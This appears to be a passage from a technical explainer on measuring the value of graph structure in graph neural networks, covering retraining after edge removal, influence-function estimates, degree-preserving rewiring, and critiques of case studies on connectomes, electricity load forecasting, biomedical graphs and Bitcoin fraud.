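Training without any edges gives one number for the whole graph. To measure the value of each edge separately, the experimenter has to retrain the model once per edge. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, published in March 2026, describes such a procedure for yearly scores of 139 countries on 16 aspects of democracy. An edge from freedom of expression to suffrage, for example, means that past scores for freedom of expression help to predict suffrage. Sixteen aspects allow 16 × 15 = 240 such edges. The procedure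 is:

1. Remove one edge and keep all the others.
2. Estimate the model again with the same settings.
3. At each time in the held-out period, subtract the full model's forecast loss from the new model's.
4. Apply a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference could be due to chance and allows for forecast errors that are correlated over time.
5. Restore the edge and move on to the next one. The final network keeps only the edges whose removal made the forecasts significantly worse.

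The final network had 166 edges. Its forecast error was 0.01311, compared with 0.01323 for the network with all 240, so leaving out the other 74 together did not increase the error. This check is important because single-edge tests can miss redundant edges. The selection can also keep unneeded edges by chance. If no edge mattered, 240 tests at the 5% level would still keep about 12.

A month later, the same three researchers gave the same name to a different procedure. In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) set one variable's contribution to zero and do not retrain, so they measure how much the trained model relies on that variable. Removing "equal protection" from the forecast of suffrage raised the squared error by only about 0.003%, but the p-value was about 0.000000015. They call this edge "forecast-necessary" and conclude that the model cannot recover its contribution.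 Testing a frozen model can't support that conclusion, because the other components have no chance to adapt, as they acknowledge among the paper's limitations. The March paper refers readers to this one for the full account of its method, which leaves some doubt about whether the 166 edges were selected by retraining.

#### The cost

Retraining a small time-series model 240 times is practical. But if a graph has 10,000 edges and the model takes an hour to train, retraining it once per edge takes 10,000 hours. With five seeds per edge, it takes 50,000 hours, or almost six years on one machine.

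Noise is an even bigger obstacle. With five seeds per condition, Arai and Inoue could reliably detect a difference of about 0.005 from removing or shuffling *all* the references. A single edge usually has a far smaller effect, and detecting an effect one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many training runs, even with unlimited test data. Starting every run from the same initial parameters reduces the noise, but the result may then apply only to that starting point.

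### Estimating the result instead of retraining

An influence function uses only the existing model to estimate how retraining would change it. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives one for edge removal in a simplified GCN.

Training ends where the training loss is lowest, so the slope of the loss at that point is zero. Removing an edge changes the representations of nearby nodes. The slope at the old parameters is then no longer zero, and the lowest point has moved. The estimated change in the parameters θ is

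change in θ ≈ −H⁻¹ · g

g = (1/N) · Σ_v [ ∇ℓ(z_v + δ_v, y_v) − ∇ℓ(z_v, y_v) ]

Here z_v is the representation of training node v, δ_v is the change in z_v when the edge is removed, y_v is the node's label, and N is the number of training nodes. ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss ℓ with respect to the parameters, so g is the new slope. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the training loss curves. In a model with one parameter, a new slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 4 change the parameter by −0.05. The experimenter inverts H once, and then needs only the slopes for nearby nodes to handle each further edge.

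The simplified GCN has no nonlinear steps between layers, so its training loss is convex and training can't end up in separate local minima. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the estimate, which is tighter when training penalizes large parameters more strongly and looser when removing the edge changes the gradients a lot. They also assume that the effects of removing several edges add up, which is a poor assumption when the edges are redundant.

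#### A version for ordinary GNNs

The loss of an ordinary GNN has many local minima, and retraining may end at a different one for reasons unrelated to the missing edge. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, therefore estimate only where the parameters would move if training continued from their current values without the edge, with a penalty for moving far.

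They also include a term that earlier versions left out. Removing an edge changes the validation loss in two ways:

change in validation loss ≈ effect of the new parameters + effect of the missing messages

Removing an edge from a frozen model changes the loss only through the missing messages. The slope of the loss with respect to the edge's entries in A can be used to approximate this change, ΔL. Retraining without the edge also changes the model's parameters, which can further affect the loss.

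In the experiments, the two effects were similar in size but almost uncorrelated (−0.07). The ΔL of a single edge in a frozen model therefore leaves out an effect about as large as itself and is almost useless for predicting that effect's direction. If the two effects vary equally and independently, ΔL accounts for about half of the variation in the total.

Heo and colleagues compared their predictions with actual changes in validation loss for a four-layer GCN on Cora, a graph of scientific papers and their citations. The correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.49 for an earlier method. These figures aren't directly comparable, because their method was tested against fine-tuning under the same penalty that the formula assumes, while the earlier method was tested against retraining from the original starting point without that penalty. The 0.88 therefore shows that the formula predicts small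 adjustments near the current parameters well, which is easier than predicting the result of full retraining.

They also tested the method by training on edited graphs. They made the edge changes that the method predicted would reduce validation loss, using validation accuracy to choose how many to make, and then trained and tested on the new graph. Test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on CiteSeer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed. Only the improvement on Cora clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

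Heo and colleagues list two remaining weaknesses of influence functions, the joint effect of several edits and very deep GNNs. The first is a serious gap for edge-removal experiments, which usually remove a whole set of edges, such as those of a hub. Influence functions are most useful for narrowing thousands of edges down to a few candidates, which the experimenter can then test by retraining.

### When retraining recovers the loss

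If a model trained without the edges does as well as the original, that architecture can do the task without them. The original model may still use the edges, as Arai and Inoue's trained models did.

As with fine-tuning, the new model may use other information, such as the words of scientific articles instead of their citations. Its success shows that the words contain enough information, but not that the original model used them.

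Whether to measure the value of the structure or a model's reliance on it depends on the decision. A company considering whether to pay for a database of connections needs to know the value of the structure, since it can train a model without the database. An operator whose sensor network sometimes loses links needs to know how much the current model relies on them, since nobody will retrain it during an outage. An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses applicants' social connections also needs to measure reliance. Even if the bank could train an equally accurate model without those connections, its current model may still use them.

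## Rewiring the graph instead of removing edges

Rewiring keeps the number of edges the same but moves their endpoints, so that nodes exchange messages with different neighbours. This tests whether it matters which nodes the edges join, while removing edges tests whether the model needs those edges at all. If a traffic model trained on random connections between road sensors forecasts as well as one trained on the real road network, the models probably benefit from averaging several sensors rather than from information about how the roads connect them.

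Placing all the edges at random is a weak control because it spreads them fairly evenly, which also removes the hubs. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the hubs because each node has the same number of edges as before.

### The double-edge swap

The usual algorithm exchanges the endpoints of two edges at a time. Take four nodes, a, b, c and d, with only the edges a–b and c–d:

1. Pick two edges at random, here a–b and c–d.
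2. Exchange their second endpoints, which gives a–d and c–b.
3. If either new edge joins a node to itself or already exists, reject the swap and pick again.
4. Otherwise, replace the old edges with the new ones.
5. Repeat until the graph has had enough swaps.

Each of the four nodes has one edge before the swap and one after. If the edges are directed, a→b and c→d become a→d and c→b, so a and c still have one outgoing edge each, and b and d still have one incoming edge each. Undirected edges can also become a–c and b–d.

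The algorithm cannot change some graphs. The four-node graph from the opening section also contains a–c and b–c, so any swap of a–b and c–d would duplicate one of them. Every other pair of edges shares a node, and swapping them either changes nothing or creates a self-loop. Node c is joined to every other node, so no other graph has the same degrees. Similarly, a hub with edges to nearly every node in a large graph will keep nearly all its neighbours, however many swaps the experimenter makes.

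Each swap moves two edges. After s random swaps per edge, the share of edges that have never moved is about e^(−2s), which is 14% after one swap per edge and almost zero after ten.

### What else a swap changes

Suppose a graph consists of two separate triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, and the nodes of each triangle belong to one class. Replacing edges a–b and d–e with a–e and d–b turns the two triangles into a ring of six nodes.

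| | Before | After one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Degree of each node | 2 | 2 |
| Triangles | 2 | 0 |
| Separate pieces | 2 | 1 |
| Other nodes within two steps of each node | 2 | 4 |
| Edges between nodes of the same class | 6 | 4 |

Because the degrees stay the same, each node still sums or averages the same number of messages. This avoids much of the distribution shift that removal causes. But the swap also changes clustering (how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other), path lengths and the similarity of neighbours. For example, a node in a two-layer GNN could draw on two other nodes before the swap and four afterwards, so a change in the model's performance might come from this wider reach.

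Degree-preserving rewiring leaves hubs as hubs, so it can test whether it matters which nodes a hub is joined to, but not whether the model benefits from having hubs. Some studies preserve less. Arai and Inoue, for example, shuffled patent references in a way that kept the number of references each claim makes but not the number it receives. Others add a stricter control. After degree-preserving rewiring, Kendiukhov ran the test described earlier, which also matches gene pairs on how strongly their activity correlates.

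### A fruit fly's wiring

In April 2026, Dhiman used rewiring to test a claim about connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. The claim was that a network wired like the fruit fly's visual system learns more efficiently than a randomly wired one.

The networks had the same number of nodes, edges and self-loops, and the same 734 trainable parameters. Many edges can share one parameter. Dhiman trained the networks for five or ten steps, with three random seeds, to predict which way a light or dark boundary moved, and recorded the loss and the average activity of the nodes. Each gap in the table is the control's value minus the connectome's, so a positive gap means the connectome had the lower loss or activity.

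| Starting parameters | Control graph | Steps | Loss gap | Activity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the connectome | Random | 5 | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| Trained on the connectome | Random | 10 | 0.0583 | 0.6397 |
| Shared random start | Random | 5 | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| Shared random start | Random | 10 | −0.0020 | 0.0202 |
| Shared random start | Degree-preserving | 5 | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |
| Shared random start | Degree-preserving | 10 | −0.0018 | −0.0087 |

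In the first comparison, both networks started from parameters that earlier training had fitted to the connectome. The randomly wired network was therefore in much the same position as a frozen model on a rewired graph. Its loss was higher, but the gap shrank by two thirds between the fifth and tenth steps, as we would expect if the network was adapting to its own wiring. The gap vanished when both networks started from the same random parameters.

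The shared start reduced the activity gap at five steps from 1.2056 to 0.0323, and the degree-preserving graph then removed the rest, though Dhiman credits the graph with removing the gap. A larger test with five rewired graphs and three seeds gave similar results, with a loss gap of 0.0017 and an activity gap of −0.0108.

The study undermines the evidence for an advantage, but it doesn't show that the wiring is irrelevant, because ten steps cover only the beginning of training. In the larger test, the average loss after five steps was 0.516 for the connectome and 0.517 for the rewired graphs. Dhiman's formula adds the squared errors of the two coordinates that describe a direction, but standard loss functions often average them. If the code averaged them, a network that always output zero would score 0.5, so neither kind of network had learned anything useful after five steps.

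The rewired graphs also stayed close to the original. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps per graph, or about 0.17 per edge, which can move at most a third of the edges. If Dhiman picked edges at random, the swaps moved only about 28% of them, because some edges moved more than once. Comparing the connectome with a graph that keeps at least two thirds of its edges could easily miss an effect of the wiring.

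#### A more thorough shuffle

In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) rewired a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* with 297 neurons and 3,604 directed edges. Their shuffled graphs kept only 4.94% of those edges on average. They used each graph as a reservoir, a network whose internal connections stay fixed while a linear readout learns from its activity, and trained a new readout for each one.

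Shuffling the connections improved the reservoir's performance, including its memory capacity, which measures how well the readout can reconstruct earlier inputs. It also made performance more sensitive to settings such as input strength.

These changes may come from larger weights rather than from the wiring itself. Researchers usually scale a reservoir's weights to give the matrix a chosen spectral radius, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue and controls the strength of feedback. Swaps preserve degrees but not the spectral radius. The shuffled matrices had a smaller radius before scaling, so scaling gave them larger weights. For example, if shuffling reduces the radius from 10 to 8, every weight is 25% larger after scaling than it would have been without shuffling.

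When the researchers set every weight to 1 or −1, shuffling instead raised the radius and lowered performance. Shuffling also connected the neurons of the worm's pharynx to the rest of the network, although they form a separate piece in the real connectome. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wiring from that of the scaling.

### Neighbours or shared parameters?

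A GNN differs from a collection of separate models in two ways: it uses the same parameters for every node, and it reads the node's neighbours. Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, published a method in October for measuring the two contributions separately. It compares five kinds of model, each trained on the graph it is tested on:

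- a separate network for each node
- one network shared by all nodes, which reads no neighbours
- a GNN with an empty graph
- the same GNN with the real graph
- the same GNN with a rewired graph

The shared network and the empty-graph GNN both ignore neighbours, but the GNN has more layers. Comparing the GNN's results on the real and empty graphs therefore measures the benefit of the edges without including the benefit of the extra layers.

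The researchers applied the method to 500 low-voltage feeders (local power lines) in the UK and to 319 individual customers. They used past demand to join each node to its five strongest neighbours. They kept the training periods short so that each node's own history would contain little information. The table gives the average forecast error across nodes, with each node's error divided by the standard deviation of its demand during training.

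| Model | Feeders, 30 hours | Feeders, 10 days | Customers, 11 days | Customers, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1.0509 | 0.8956 | 0.3030 | 0.2776 |
| Shared network | 0.9074 | 0.8013 | 0.2804 | 0.2770 |
| GNN, empty graph | 0.8894 | 0.7941 | 0.2827 | 0.2797 |
| GNN, real graph | 0.8808 | 0.7745 | 0.2775 | 0.2752 |

On the feeders, sharing parameters closed 84% of the gap between the separate networks and the GNN when the models had 30 hours of data, and 78% when they had 10 days. These figures are high partly because the separate networks overfitted. With a simpler linear model for each feeder as the baseline, the figures were 63% and 71%.

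The edges reduced the GNN's error on the feeders by 0.0086 and 0.0196. On the customers they reduced it by about 0.005 in both periods, but these gains were not clearly different from zero given the variation between training seeds.

#### Edges stored twice

If two nodes were each selected as the other's neighbour, the code stored their edge twice and gave it double weight. The rewired graphs had no double edges, so comparing them directly with the original graph would have mixed the effect of different neighbours with the effect of different weights. To avoid this, the researchers also trained the GNN on the original graph with every edge stored once.

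| | Feeders, 30 hours | Feeders, 10 days | Customers, 11 days | Customers, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from edges, some stored twice | 0.0086 | 0.0196 | 0.0051 | 0.0046 |
| Gain from edges, all stored once | 0.0069 | 0.0191 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 |
| Rise in error after rewiring | 0.0036 | 0.0178 | 0.0046 | −0.0082 |
| Nodes within two steps, real graph | 135 | 135 | 40 | 44 |
| Nodes within two steps, rewired graph | 144 | 144 | 73 | 76 |

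Storing each edge once removed almost all of the gain for the customers at 60 days. For the feeders, rewiring removed 52% of the gain at 30 hours and 93% at 10 days.

The 52% came from only three rewired graphs, one for each training seed. The researchers then generated ten more and trained the GNN on each with three seeds. Rewiring removed 116% of the gain on average (range 53% to 188%), and seven of the ten graphs gave a larger error than the empty graph. A rewiring experiment therefore needs several random graphs as well as several training seeds.

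The customers' results are harder to interpret, because rewiring nearly doubled the number of nodes within two steps. As in the example with two triangles, the original neighbours were often neighbours of each other, and the swaps broke up these clusters. The GNN had two graph layers, so after rewiring it could use information from many more customers, which might explain why its error fell at 60 days. On the feeders, the number of nodes within two steps hardly changed.

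Rewiring also made much less difference to the separate networks than to the GNN. When Campagne and colleagues gave the separate networks the average of their neighbours' inputs, the error on the feeders at 30 hours fell by 0.0515. Using the average over rewired neighbours instead lowered it by 0.0505, or 98% as much.

The effect of rewiring also depended on the error measure. At 30 hours, rewiring raised the GNN's average error per feeder but lowered its error on the total demand of all 500 feeders, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

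### Two biomedical networks

Random edges also worsened performance in two models of gene activity, although neither study fully describes its procedure. In *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Passigan, Zhu and Ning (2025) trained a graph attention network to predict how drugs change the activity of 978 genes. The graph links drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes. They tested the network on drugs whose molecular structures were absent from training, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the 50 most strongly active genes in each sample.

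The model scored 0.708 with the real edges and 0.537 with shuffled ones, while a network without a graph scored 0.683. Passigan and colleagues conclude that the graph's relationships are essential to the model's advantage. But they don't say whether they retrained the model on the shuffled edges, or whether the shuffle preserved each node's degree.

If the researchers kept the model frozen, much of the 0.171 drop could come from messages unlike those it saw in training. If they retrained it, the model failed to learn to ignore edges that made it perform worse than a network without a graph. In either case, the original graph model's advantage over the network without a graph was only 0.025, and it almost disappeared when the researchers split the drugs at random, so that many test drugs resembled training drugs.

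The second model, GraCE-VAE, predicts gene activity after an experiment alters one or two genes. In *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data*, Zhang, Li and Zheleva (2025) replaced half the edges in the model's network of genes and biological pathways with random ones. They report averages over ten training seeds throughout, which implies that they retrained the model for this test, though they don't say so. They kept the size of the graph comparable but don't mention node degrees.

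For single alterations, R², the share of variation the predictions explain, fell from 0.945 to 0.927. A similar model without the network scored 0.902, so the half-random network still seemed to help. For pairs of alterations, R² fell from 0.785 to 0.779, well within the variation between seeds.

### Rewiring a frozen model

Rewiring an edge in a frozen model's input graph removes the correct message, as deleting the edge would, but it also adds a wrong one that the model was not trained to ignore.

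In the earlier example, nine of a node's ten neighbours always send 1 and the tenth sends the right answer, 0 or 2. Suppose the experimenter rewires some of the node's edges, each to a node elsewhere in the graph of the same kind as the old neighbour. A new constant neighbour also sends 1, but a new informative neighbour sends 0 or 2 at random, regardless of the original node's right answer.

| Edges changed | Loss after removal | Loss after rewiring |
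|---|---|---|
| Three constant edges | 9 | 0 |
| The informative edge | 2 | 2 |

Judged by removal, the three constant edges look more important than the informative one. Rewiring corrects this, because the sum keeps its usual size.

But rewiring still exaggerates the value of the informative edge. The new neighbour sends the wrong number half the time, and each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the average loss is 2. A model that ignored the message and always predicted 1 would have a loss of 1. So half the loss after rewiring comes from losing the informative message, and the other half comes from relying on the new neighbour's message. Retraining on the rewired graph would remove the second half of the loss by letting the model learn to ignore that message.

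Wrong messages are likely to do more harm in graphs whose edges mostly join nodes with the same label. Heo and colleagues estimated how individual edge changes affect a GCN's validation loss. Adding an edge helped more when the two nodes had the same label, and deleting one helped more when their labels differed. Random swaps in a graph with mostly same-label edges tend to do harm both by removing edges within a class and by adding edges between classes.

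Some researchers rewire the graph under a frozen model to measure this sensitivity. In a test described in *ConflictGuide* (2026), a GNN trains on the intact graph and then receives 30% of its messages from the wrong nodes. These nodes have similar degrees to the original senders but are not neighbours of the receiving node. The test averages the loss over five random rewirings and treats the result as a measure of robustness, which is more accurate than treating it as the value of the original edges.

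Shuffling can also leave the edges in place and exchange the values attached to them. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) studies models that learn a rotation for each edge and apply it to the messages. It examines whether the models use the combined rotation around closed loops. One test shuffled the rotations among the edges of a frozen model, and another removed them all. Both changed the rotation at individual edges as well as around loops, so neither could isolate the effect of the loops.

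### Reading removal and rewiring together

If removing edges from a frozen model does much more damage than rewiring them, as with the three constant edges, the model probably depends more on the usual number of messages than on which neighbours send them. If rewiring does more damage, the model performs fairly well without the right messages but worse when wrong ones replace them. This can happen when another path supplies the same information.

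To measure the value of the structure, the experimenter compares models retrained with the real edges, with rewired edges and with none.

| Result after retraining | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three perform about equally well | The model doesn't need the edges for this task | Patent references |
| Real and rewired edges do equally well, and both beat none | Neighbours help, but it hardly matters which | Separate networks for feeders, 30 hours |
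| Real edges beat none, and none beats rewired | The right neighbours help and the wrong ones do harm | GNN for feeders, 30 hours |
| Real edges do worst | The real neighbours mislead the model | Bitcoin transactions |

Rewired graphs alone are also a poor control for the feeders, because the real graph beat the average rewired graph by 0.0080 but beat the empty graph by only 0.0069.

In the Bitcoin example, Maganti (2026, *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*) trained GraphSAGE to detect fraudulent transactions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.290 with the real edges, 0.316 with none and 0.380 with shuffled ones. According to Maganti, the real edges hurt because fraudulent transactions mostly have legitimate neighbours, whose messages make the fraud look legitimate.

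The result may depend on how Maganti trained the model. According to the paper, the model in this test was trained without transactions from the test period. But elsewhere in the paper, GraphSAGE scored 0.689 when trained that way and 0.294 when the training graph included the test period. The score of 0.290 with real edges is much closer to 0.294, so real edges may do worst only when the model trains on the whole graph.
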